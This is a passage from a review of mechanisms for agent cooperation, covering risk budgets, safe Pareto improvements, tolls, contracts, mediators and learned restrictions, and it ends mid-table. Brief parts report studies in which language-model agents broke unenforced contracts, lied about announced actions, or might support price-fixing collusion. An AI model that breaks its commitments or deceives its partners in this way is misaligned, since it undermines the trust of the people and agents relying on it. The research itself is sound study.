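*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent with any chance of cooperating cannot avoid the risk of exploitation. The paper calls a strategy safe if its expected payoff is at least the agent's minimax value, the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. A strategy is ε-safe if it falls short of that value by at most ε. Safety here means protecting the agent's own payoff, not avoiding harm to others or following a designer's specification. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only constant defection is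 perfectly safe.

Their method, ARCTIC, gives an agent a budget for risk and lets it grow:

1. The agent starts with a budget ε between 0 and 1.
2. In each round, it gives weight ε to the belief that its partner will return cooperation and weight 1 − ε to the belief that its partner is an adversary. It then plays its best response to this mixture.
3. If its expected payoff in the round was above its minimax value, it adds the surplus to its budget. If the payoff was below, it subtracts the shortfall.

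A partner that cooperates thus adds to the budget for further cooperation, while one that defects uses it up. In a simple case of Roman and colleagues' model, the agent's chance of cooperating in each round can be as high as the sum of its chances in the previous two rounds. It then grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.6 per round. At this rate, an agent that starts by cooperating 1% of the time reaches full cooperation in about ten rounds, so what it loses through early caution becomes negligible in a long game.

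The researchers trained agents with small neural networks and ran them for 100 rounds. Mutual defection yields 25 over the whole game, while mutual cooperation yields 75 in their Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in their Stag Hunt.

| Agent | Dilemma, with a copy | Dilemma, with a defector | Stag Hunt, with a copy | Stag Hunt, with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
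| Trained to expect reciprocity | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, starting budget 0 | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting budget 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

By starting with a full budget, an ARCTIC agent lost less than 0.3 points against a defector but gained 11 points with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 46 in the Stag Hunt. Starting with no budget almost eliminated cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where two cautious agents each waited for the other to go first. Ordinary learners did not have this problem in the Stag Hunt, but they lost nearly everything to a defector.

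Using ARCTIC requires knowing the minimax value and what counts as cooperation, and both are hard to determine in larger environments. ARCTIC also protects only a minimum payoff, so a partner could give the agent slightly more than its minimax value and keep the rest of the gains without ever triggering a response.

An owner would probably accept a commitment that limits possible losses more readily than an unconditional ban on defecting. But an agent that goes back to defecting when its budget runs out isn't under a safety constraint as defined earlier, because its restraint depends on how much it has gained or lost by not defecting.

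### Giving up actions in turn

In the disarmament games described earlier, players deal with the same exposure by giving up actions step by step, and either player can stop at any point.

Deng and Conitzer prove a simple test for whether a planned sequence of steps can be an equilibrium. The plan passes if, at every step, the player about to move will end up with at least as much as it could guarantee itself in the game as it stands. A player who stops early has to expect the worst response that the other player's remaining actions allow.

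The earlier game with the Painful action passes this test, and the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma fails it.

Players who limit their probability of defecting can sometimes do better than they would under mutual cooperation. Deng and Conitzer consider a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 12 while the other player gets 0. If each player defects half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely and each player gets an average of (3 + 12 + 0 + 1)/4 = 4.

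The players can reach this outcome in small steps. Suppose the first player lowers the ceiling on its own chance of defecting from 1 to 8/11. If the second player stops the process there and always defects, it gets

$$\tfrac{8}{11}\times 1+\tfrac{3}{11}\times 12=4,$$

the same as it will get by continuing. It can then lower its own ceiling to about 0.63, which puts the first player in the same position. The ceilings approach one half, and slightly smaller steps would make both players strictly prefer to continue. Deng and Conitzer prove a general version of this result. Players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs, or better, if it gives both more than they could guarantee themselves at the start.

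To verify a full ban, a player has to see that the other player's action is gone before making its own next move, and has to know that the action can't come back. Physical weapons can meet these conditions better than software, because an owner can delete an action from an agent and later reinstall the old version.

Ceilings on probabilities are harder to check, because a single defection doesn't prove that a player has exceeded a ceiling of 50%. Deng and Conitzer suggest relying on a long record of behaviour, or tying the ban to a public random event. For example, if a player can't defect on cloudy days and 30% of days are cloudy, its ceiling is 70%. They also note that the probabilities can represent quantities, such as the share of a budget that a country spends on weapons, which outsiders may find easier to measure.

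### Restricting one's representatives

Owners can also agree to restrict the agents that act for them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), each owner has a representative whose strategic ability they trust. By default, the owners tell their representatives to do as well as they can. They can instead agree that their representatives will consider only certain actions and value outcomes differently from the owners. The agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if no owner can end up worse off than by default.

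In their opening example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country's representative either demands the desert or holds back, and relies on either troops or lawyers. Troops defeat lawyers, so by default both sides use troops.

| With troops | Other demands | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Hold back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

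If both sides use lawyers, the outcome changes only when both demand the desert. They then go to court and get 1 each, instead of going to war and losing 5 each.

A ban on troops alone isn't a safe improvement. With lawyers instead of troops, demanding the desert gives each representative a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both demand it and get 1. A country whose representative would have won the desert unopposed is then worse off by 1.

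The owners can fix the problem by both banning troops and telling their representatives to treat a double demand as if it still meant a loss of 5. The representatives then face the same numbers as before, so they will make the same choices if they play identical games in the same way. They now go to court when they would have gone to war, and the payoffs of all other outcomes stay the same.

It is easy to see whether a country has sent troops, but harder to check how its representative values a double demand. Aliceland could secretly give its representative the true value of 1, and the representative would then demand the desert every time. Bobbesia's representative would still treat a double demand as a disaster, so it may learn to let Aliceland have the desert. A single demand would not prove that Aliceland had cheated, because honest representatives also make demands.

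Sauerberg and Oesterheld object that these agreements are credible only if the way a representative decides is highly transparent, which may be impossible if the representative is a person or a committee. Software is more promising. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies safe improvements in games where each player submits a program that can respond to the other programs' source code.

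Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for promises that an outsider can check after the game from what the players did, such as a promise not to take certain actions. Another example is a token game, in which the players first make moves that have no direct effect, such as writing a choice on a slip of paper and turning it over. They agree beforehand what they will actually do for each possible result of these moves.

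In their version of the dispute over a seaway, a country can pursue its claim with its navy or through a diplomatic announcement. The agreement turns a payoff of v in this contest into 0.6v + 2.

| Result | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One navy, one announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Two announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Two navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The published table gives −5.5 for two navies, but the formula gives −4. The token game is the original contest on a different scale, so the players should make the same choices. Each result is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

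The countries produce the new payoffs with public lotteries over real actions. For instance, after two "navy" slips, they toss a coin to choose between war, which gives each country −10, and joint control, which gives each 2. Outsiders can check the slips, the lottery and the final actions, so they will almost certainly detect a breach.

The countries still need a penalty for breaking the agreement. The lottery that produces the payoffs of 5 and 2 sometimes requires one country to accept an outcome worth −1 to it. That country would get 10 if it broke the agreement at that point and claimed only the disputed waters. Even if detection were certain, the penalty from the courts or from lost reputation would have to be more than 11.

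## How do constraints compare with tolls, contracts, mediators and repeated play?

If agents obey a constraint only because breaking it would cost them money, an authority could charge for the unwanted action instead of forbidding it. Agents can also cooperate without a ban if they pay one another, let a mediator decide for them, or expect to meet again. Each of these methods depends on something that may not be available.

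| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Power to block actions |
| Toll or fine | Someone who can observe actions and collect payments |
| Contract | Payments that agents can make to one another, and a way to enforce them |
| Mediator | A third party that agents trust to act for them |
| Repetition | Partners who recognise each other and are likely to meet again |
| Reputation | A reliable record of how each agent has treated others |

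Tolls and contracts are forms of reward shaping, which changes what agents gain from their actions and leaves the actions themselves available.

### Closing roads or charging for them

Oesterle compared road closures with tolls in simulated traffic. At each junction, drivers chose the route that looked best at that moment. With tolls, each driver minimised travel time plus v times the toll, where v is how much the driver values money. A driver with a v of 0 ignores tolls, and one with a v of 5 will take a long detour to avoid them.

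The time needed to drive along a road carrying f cars was

$$l(f)=a+b\left(\frac{f}{c}\right)^{d},$$

where a is the time on an empty road, c is the road's capacity, and b and d set how fast congestion builds up. One more car slows each of the f cars by about l′(f), so the total delay it causes is f·l′(f), which equals d(l(f) − a). The toll scheme charged roughly this amount and adjusted it gradually as traffic changed. The authority therefore only had to know d and how much slower each road was than when empty.

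On a random network of 59 junctions, road closures and tolls each cut average travel time by about 3% compared with no intervention. With tolls, drivers who valued money more tended to travel for longer, by about 0.74 time steps for each extra unit of v (a driver's value of money), whereas travel time with a closure was unrelated to v.

Oesterle also used a family of networks that generalise Braess's paradox, in which closing a road speeds up everyone's journey. On these networks, closures beat tolls by a few percentage points. Tolls again treated drivers unequally, but for some routes they slowed the drivers who cared most about money, and for others those who cared least.

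The toll formula was at a disadvantage in these networks. The shortcut that causes the problem never gets congested, so the formula sets its toll at zero and can discourage drivers only by charging for the roads that lead to it. In theory, this could work just as well if all drivers valued money equally, but these drivers didn't. An authority free to set any toll could make the shortcut too expensive for everyone who cares about money at all, which would effectively close it to them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this toll formula than against tolls in general.

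Closures also had an advantage in the comparison, because Oesterle knew in advance which ones would work. He searched for a random network in which closing one road helped, and the best closures in the Braess networks follow from how those networks are built. The experiments therefore show how much a good closure can achieve, but not whether an authority could find one. A closure can also help some traffic and harm the rest. In a network that combines two Braess paradoxes, the closure that helps drivers on one route lengthens the journey from 25 to 26 when most of the traffic is on another.

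Tolling looked much worse when Oesterle counted tolls as a cost to drivers. But the authority still has that money, and if it returned the revenue in fixed payments, drivers as a group would lose only time. The unequal travel times are harder to judge, because a driver may avoid a toll out of poverty or because they have plenty of time. Slowing the poor driver seems unfair, as Oesterle argues, but sending the driver with time to spare on a detour leaves the fast road to people in more of a hurry.

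### Contracts between learning agents

Under a contract, agents pay each other instead of an authority. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents agree on such payments before they play. In their main example, a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma owes the other player 1.5. The table applies this contract to the payoffs used earlier, which are the paper's payoffs with 3 added to each.

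| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns a player 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would also make cooperating the better choice. Both players want to sign because each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

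The commitment is essential. In earlier work on "gifting", agents could reward each other but didn't have to, which leaves the game's equilibria unchanged.

Contracts can also assign roles, which a uniform ban can't do. In the game Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, but apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river. It's best for one agent to clean while another eats. A self-interested agent wouldn't promise to clean for nothing, but it may agree to clean if the agents eating apples give it some of their reward for each piece of waste it removes.

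Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total payoff. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The proof relies on a single agent making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If more than one agent may propose contracts, the total payoff can fall short of the maximum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single proposer can charge the other player a signing fee of 1. The other player then gets 1, the same as without a deal, and the proposer gets 3, whereas a ban on defection would give each of them 2.

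In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents trained separately, or with gifting, did much worse. In harder games such as Cleanup with four or eight agents, agents struggled under ordinary training because they had to learn how to respond to contracts while also learning which ones to propose. The researchers therefore had agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts, then learn to propose and accept them. Agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the group's reward in almost all the harder games.

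Designers wrote part of these contracts. In a game about overharvesting, for instance, they decided that an agent should pay for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby, and the agents chose only how much. A designer who can write that clause can also forbid the action. The contract's advantage is that agents can set the payment themselves and refuse a bad deal.

Payments can also vary with the agents' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reward-difference scheme of Altmann and colleagues swaps the payoffs when only one player defects, so the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 3. The payment therefore grows with the stakes, unlike a fixed fine. But the scheme depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly to their neighbours. An agent that exaggerates its losses could impose undeserved penalties on others, and if all agents stop taking part, mutual defection becomes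 an equilibrium again.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested four kinds of mechanism on language models. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models. The four social dilemmas were:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs used earlier.
- **Public goods game**, with three players and a multiplication factor of 1.5.
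- **Traveler's Dilemma**, in which two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.
- **Trust Game**, in which one player decides whether to invest another $4 in the other's business, and the second player decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each player 10, but the second player could keep all 20.

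The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models may behave differently.

With repetition, the same players met repeatedly and saw the results of their last three rounds. Payoffs were weighted as if each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. With mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them, and they knew beforehand what it would do. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

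In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone fully cooperates. The figures for single games are the study's average payoffs, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
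| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts worked best overall, mainly because they did far better than the other mechanisms in the public goods game. One good proposal was often enough, since all the players could vote for it. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest.

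Reputation did worst, and giving the models more information made it less effective. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Theory also failed to predict where repetition would help most. If players punish a defection by defecting forever, they can sustain cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma when the chance of another round is at least one quarter, but in the Trust Game only when it is at least five eighths. Yet the models cooperated much more in the Trust Game.

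The last column comes from replicator dynamics, a simulation of users switching to whichever models earn the most. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones gain share over 1,000 steps. Reputation has no result because the simulation is computed from fixed match-ups, and partners under Reputation change constantly.

Models that used the mechanisms poorly lost their share of the population, so the rise to about 1 doesn't mean that any model learned to cooperate. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85. The population also included only six models, so a model trained to exploit the mechanisms might do better than any of them.

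Tewolde and colleagues also tried a Stag Hunt, where the ranking of the mechanisms was almost reversed. Average payoffs, out of a possible 5, were 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with basic reputation. Players in this game only need reassurance that their partner will hunt stag, and contracts may have added complexity that confused the weaker models.

### Why bad equilibria remain

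Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation can all support cooperation among rational players. If every player prefers an outcome to the same Nash equilibrium of the original game, a mediator or a contract lets them get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation also allow this, provided that further rounds are likely enough.

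The proof uses the threat of returning to the worse equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If the chance of another round is always δ, cooperating is worth an expected total of 2/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. At the study's value of 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7.

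A mediator can make the same threat in a single round. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects on that player's behalf. When the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting independently. In the proof for contracts, every cooperator collects a payment from each other player that is large enough to outweigh any gain from defecting.

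The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that players will reach it. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. A player whose partner always defects only loses by cooperating. A player whose partner refuses the mediator and defects gets 1 whether it delegates or not. If a contract needs both signatures, a player gains nothing by signing when the other won't. Christoffersen and colleagues can rule out bad equilibria because a single proposer can make the final offer and has a reason to maximize the total payoff.

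A constraint can remove universal defection directly, but CoopEval doesn't test constraints. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately chose mechanisms that leave players free to act as they would in the original game. Delegating to a mediator comes closest to a constraint, since the player gives up its choice for that round, but players choose whether to delegate.

Adding bans to the benchmark would be complicated. In the games with two actions, a ban on defection would score 1 because cooperation would be the only action left. The Traveler's Dilemma has more actions, so a ban can leave the players a choice. If an authority forbids prices below $4, each seller can still choose $4 or $5, and does better with $4 whatever the other does. Both then earn 4, which is 0.67 on the study's scale and about the same as mediation achieved. But buyers pay more, so full cooperation in this game amounts to price-fixing.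 Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

### Keeping promises and knowing who is who

In the learning experiments and CoopEval, agents couldn't break a contract, because the software made the payments. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents that could break their contracts did so when it suited them. Telling them not to, or giving them the prospect of future dealings, reduced breaches but often left them with much lower payoffs.

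Unenforced promises are even less reliable when different models play each other. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models announced their actions before playing. Some treated the announcements as binding and others as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

Repeated play and reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents have stable identities. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so these agents may lack the lasting reputation that reciprocity requires. An owner whose agent has a bad record could replace it with a new one.

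Mediators need to be trustworthy, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that they may pursue their own interests. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, avoided this problem by building the mediator into the simulation. Their 18 language-model traders bartered goods, and a trader could accept a delivery without sending anything back. The mediator could carry out both sides of a trade or cancel it. Mediation held up best of the eight setups they compared as hostile traders joined the market. The strongest attack they devised against it cut honest traders' payoffs by 13.3%, but trade continued. A mediator run by one of the traders, or by a company that profits from each trade, might not protect honest traders as well.

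All of these mechanisms also cost money to run. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing comparisons for largely leaving out these costs. Oesterle's simulation of constraints leaves them out too, since closing a road in it is free, while real authorities have to pay for barriers and patrols.

### When is a constraint the better tool?

Constraints have a clear advantage where agents can't make payments that matter to them. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone who receives it as compensation than to its owner. Constraints also block an action for everyone, whereas payments affect agents unequally, as they did in Oesterle's traffic experiments.

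Irreversible harm is another reason to prefer a constraint. Suppose an agent can gain 60 by catching the last breeding fish in a lake, but owns only 50. No fine it could pay would deter it. A reinforcement learner also discovers a fine by breaking the rule and paying. That is acceptable if the harm is a traffic delay, but the fish stock won't recover while the agent learns. A shield blocks the action the first time the agent tries it.

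Constraints can also work on agents that nobody can identify. A closed road stops every car, but tolls and reputation systems require knowing whom to charge or whose record to update.

A constraint has these advantages only if it blocks the action. A ban backed only by fines needs an authority that can identify the agent and collect the money, just as a toll does.

Constraints do worse when agents know something important that the designer doesn't. Suppose two drivers want to use a road, and each car on it delays other people by a total of 5. The first driver is in a hurry and would gain 10, while the second would gain 2, but the authority can't tell which driver is which.

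| Rule | Who uses the road | Total gain, including other people's delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both drivers | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Road closed | Nobody | 0 |
| Toll of 5 | First driver | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The toll itself doesn't change the total, because the authority gains what the driver pays. The toll works without the authority knowing who is in a hurry. An exemption for urgent journeys would require that knowledge, and both drivers would have a reason to claim the exemption.

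A simulation by Christoffersen and colleagues has a similar structure. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge and loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses 1. The ambulance can offer to pay the cars to hold back, and agents trained with such contracts did much better than agents trained separately. A speed limit on all vehicles would have slowed the ambulance too.

To set a toll, the authority instead has to know how much harm the action causes. If it underestimated the delay in the example and charged 1, both drivers would use the road, and the total would fall back to 2. The authority should therefore charge for the action if it knows the size of the harm but not the agents' needs, and block the action if it knows only that the harm would outweigh anything the agents could gain.

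## How can the right constraints be found when no one can write them by hand?

The constraints discussed so far came from designers who already understood the game. A designer who bans defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma knows the payoffs, and Chatterji and Acar could write their grid-world shields because they knew that the agents should hunt the stag. In a large Markov game, a designer would seem to need to know which action is cooperative in every state, and a designer who knew that could simply program the agents to take those actions.

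Designers can sometimes see that a rule is useful without working out what each agent will do, and Shoham and Tennenholtz give the keep-right rule for drivers as an example. But good rules take ingenuity even in simple settings, such as their traffic laws for robots on an n-by-n grid. One law prevents collisions by making every robot follow the same snaking loop around the whole grid, but a robot may then need about n² steps to reach a nearby square. A better law lets a robot reach its goal in about 2n steps more than it would need on an empty grid. That law has eight clauses, sets up a network of one-way streets, and performs this well only if there are few robots for the size of the grid.

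### How hard is it to compute a good law?

A computer could search for a law instead. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the problem, each agent moves among n states and may need to travel between some of them. A law is useful if an agent always has a permitted plan for getting from any one of those states to another, whatever permitted actions the other agents take. The law must therefore forbid enough actions to keep others from blocking the plan, while still allowing the actions the plan requires.

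Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a law-making problem. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds. In the law-making version, an agent has to pass through one state for each condition. The action that stands for "x is true" moves it forward only if the law forbids the action that stands for "x is false". Finding a useful law therefore solves the puzzle, and no known method solves such puzzles quickly in every case.

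The problem becomes polynomial, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of n, if few transitions lead out of each state (about log n) and three further conditions hold:

- The number of places an agent may need to travel between stays fixed as n grows.
- Each journey has a plan that passes through the same states every time.
- Each plan takes at most about log n / log log n steps.

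If any of the three is dropped, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on steps is severe. With a million states, the expression is about 5 (with base-2 logarithms), although the theorem allows any fixed multiple of it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also found a more realistic case in which the problem is easy. A robot's state often splits into parts, such as its position, heading and arm angle. If there are about log n parts with a few settings each, and only a few laws affect any one part, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

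These are worst-case results, and a designer has to solve the problem only once. But the problem leaves out agents' incentives to break the law.

Choosing which roads to close is harder still. *On the severity of Braess's paradox* (Roughgarden, 2006) showed that even approximating the best choice is hard in the worst case. As Oesterle summarises the result, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a travel time less than n/2 times the best possible in a network with n junctions. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve.

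If the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, the factor is 4/3. Leaving every road open already achieves this, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor than closing nothing. The course slides *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020) sketch the proof. It starts from a problem known to be hard, finding two routes through a one-way network, each with its own start and end, that share no junction. The proof builds a traffic network around this problem so that the right closures reduce the travel time to 3/2 if the two routes exist, while the travel time is at least 2 under any closures if they don't. A fast algorithm that guaranteed a factor below 4/3 would get the travel time below 2 exactly when the routes exist, which would solve the hard problem.

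Real road networks may be much easier than the ones in the proof. But an authority can't count on a general method and has to test whatever closures it finds.

### Searching for the best ban

Oesterle and Sharon designed a search algorithm, SOAR, for games where each player chooses a number from a range. SOAR relies on an equilibrium oracle, a procedure that returns the worst equilibrium of any restricted game. It works as follows:

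1. Start with every action allowed and ask the oracle for the worst equilibrium.
2. For each action that the players use in that equilibrium, create a new restriction that also forbids a narrow band around the action.
3. Ask the oracle for the worst equilibrium under each new restriction, and remember the restriction with the highest welfare so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new restriction until no actions are left, skipping any restriction already examined.

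In the Cournot duopoly above, both firms start at 36 units, so SOAR forbids a band around 36 and gradually widens it. When the band runs from 30 to 42, one firm makes 42 units and the other makes 30, and their combined profit is 2,592, the same as with no rule. A search that ended when a wider band brought no improvement would stop here, but SOAR continues and finds the better band described earlier, from 27 to 54.

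Oesterle and Sharon prove that SOAR finds an optimal restriction if the bands are narrow enough and every restricted game has a pure equilibrium. In the worst case, the search grows exponentially. For a Cournot game with outputs from 0 to 10 and a band setting of 0.1, it could branch in two at each of 100 levels, giving about 10³⁰ restrictions. In practice, SOAR made 912 oracle calls, and the number of calls grew only with the square of the range.

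That count assumes that each call takes little computation, which is reasonable for the quadratic payoffs in these experiments. The oracle can find each player's best reply with a formula, and can let the players take turns replying until neither wants to change. In a game with many players and states, a single call could take more computation than the rest of the search. SOAR also requires every player's payoffs in advance. The designer does not need to know which actions are cooperative, and supplies only the payoffs and a measure of welfare.

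### Learning restrictions from behaviour

An authority that doesn't know the payoffs can try restrictions and observe the results. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues made the authority a reinforcement learner. At each step it observes the state, but not the agents' goals or policies, and gives every agent a set of allowed actions. It then receives a reward that measures how well the whole system did.

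They tested this on the "dining diplomats" game, in which diplomats sit in a circle and each play a card. A diplomat sees only its own card and its two neighbours' cards, and gets a reward when all three match. The authority gets a reward only when every card at the table matches. The versions ranged from 5 diplomats and 3 kinds of card to 20 diplomats and 10 kinds.

The diplomats largely managed without an authority in the smallest version, but in the largest they never all matched on their own. With an authority, they all matched in more than 15–20% of steps in four of the ten runs, and the authority forbade about half of the actions. A "fully controlled" version never succeeded at this size.

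Oesterle and colleagues conclude that combining restrictions with the agents' autonomy works better than central control. But the authority had the same powers in both versions. The difference was that diplomats in the controlled version got a reward only when the whole table matched, so the comparison mainly shows that agents learn better from frequent local feedback. The diplomats also all wanted the same thing, so the experiment wasn't a social dilemma.

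The traffic experiment in Oesterle's thesis did involve conflicting interests. An authority observed how slow each of five roads was and learned which ones to close. It found the closure described earlier, which resolves Braess's paradox. But five roads allow only 32 combinations of closures, few enough to try them all in the 500,000 steps of training. The drivers also followed a fixed rule, always taking the quickest open route, so they never learned to get around the authority.

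Learning would be much slower in a real system. After each rule change, the authority would have to wait for agents to settle into new habits before it could judge the effect. Small adjustments are also a poor guide, as Oesterle notes, because slightly extending a ban may change nothing or completely change how the agents behave. People would also have to live under the rules that fail while the authority is still learning.

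Oesterle and colleagues penalised the authority for each restriction so that it would leave agents more freedom, but this didn't help. The authority dropped nearly all its restrictions early in training, and in many runs it never found any that worked, even with few diplomats.

### When the best restriction changes

A perfect restriction can become the wrong one when circumstances change. Oesterle shows this with the earlier network that combines two Braess paradoxes. Some drivers travel from junction 0 to junction 3, and others from A to B. The authority can close the road from 0 to 2, the road from 1 to 2, or both. The table shows the travel time when nearly all drivers make the same journey.

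| Closed roads | Travel time, 0 to 3 | Travel time, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| 1 to 2 only | 15 | 26 |
| 0 to 2 only | 17 | 25 |
| Both | 18 | 24 |

Each journey has its own best closure, which makes the other journey slower than it would be with every road open. If the two kinds of traffic each dominate half the time, the best permanent choice is to close only the road from 1 to 2, which lowers the average from 21 with every road open to 20.5. An authority that switches closures as traffic changes can lower it to 19.5.

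This calculation ignores the time drivers need to adjust after each switch. If traffic changes faster than drivers adjust, a permanent closure could be better. The authority also has to know which journey dominates, and drivers who understand how it decides have a reason to mislead it. For example, if the authority asks drivers for their destinations, A-to-B drivers gain by making their group look larger than it is.

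### Forbidding no more than necessary

A designer who isn't sure which actions are harmful may forbid too many. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) propose choosing a minimal law, which is a useful law that would stop being useful if any of its restrictions were removed.

In their example, robots move between stations on a ring. Each robot can move clockwise, move back or stay put, and it can see two stations in each direction. A law that makes all robots always move clockwise prevents collisions but leaves them no choice. Under a minimal law, a robot may not stay put if another robot is directly behind it, and it may move back only if the two stations behind it are empty. Robots can then stay put or move back whenever this is safe.

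The extra freedom matters when conditions change. In the Cournot duopoly, a cap of 27 units and a ban on outputs between 27 and slightly more than 54 lead to the same equilibrium. But if one firm closes, the other's most profitable output is 54 units. Under the ban it can make slightly more than that and earn almost 2,916, while under the cap it can earn only 27 × 81 = 2,187. Consumers also do better under the ban, because the price is about 66 instead of 93.

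Relaxing a law safely is hard, however. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a law would still be useful if it allowed one more action in one state. The new action may let one agent put another in a situation where the second agent doesn't know which of several environments it faces. The designer must then determine whether any plan would succeed in all of them. The problem is easy if each agent only needs to be able to carry out one known plan. An algorithm can then follow the plans step by step and forbid only the actions that would disrupt the other agent's plan.

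They also recommend simple laws, which let an agent follow the same rules in more states, so it needs fewer sensors and depends less on those it has. Finding the simplest kind of law, which permits the same actions in every state, is also NP-hard in general.

One of their examples shows that a useful and simple law can still be bad for everyone. Two players alternate between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which their interests coincide. The specification requires only that each player get the best payoff available given what the other does. "Always defect" meets this specification and is simpler than "defect in the dilemma and cooperate in the other game". Minimality and simplicity only help a designer choose among laws that meet a specification, so they can't make up for a specification that is wrong.

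### Rules in plain language

People can often state a rule more easily than they can program it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, train agents on rules written in ordinary English. Their method, SMALL, turns a sentence into a cost in four steps:

1. A language model shortens the rule to one clear sentence.
2. Another model converts the rule, and a written description of what each agent observes, into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar.
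3. A small language model judges whether the agent is breaking the rule.
4. If the answer is yes, the agent incurs a cost that is larger when the situation is more relevant to the rule. If the answer is no, the cost is zero.

The agents then learn to maximise their reward minus a multiple of this cost. Wang and colleagues tested the method on grid navigation around lava and water, on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards and each other, and on motorway driving under four rules from the UK Highway Code. The table gives results for two four-legged robots in an easy layout.

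| Version | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with the rule as an input | 12.5 | 22.4 |
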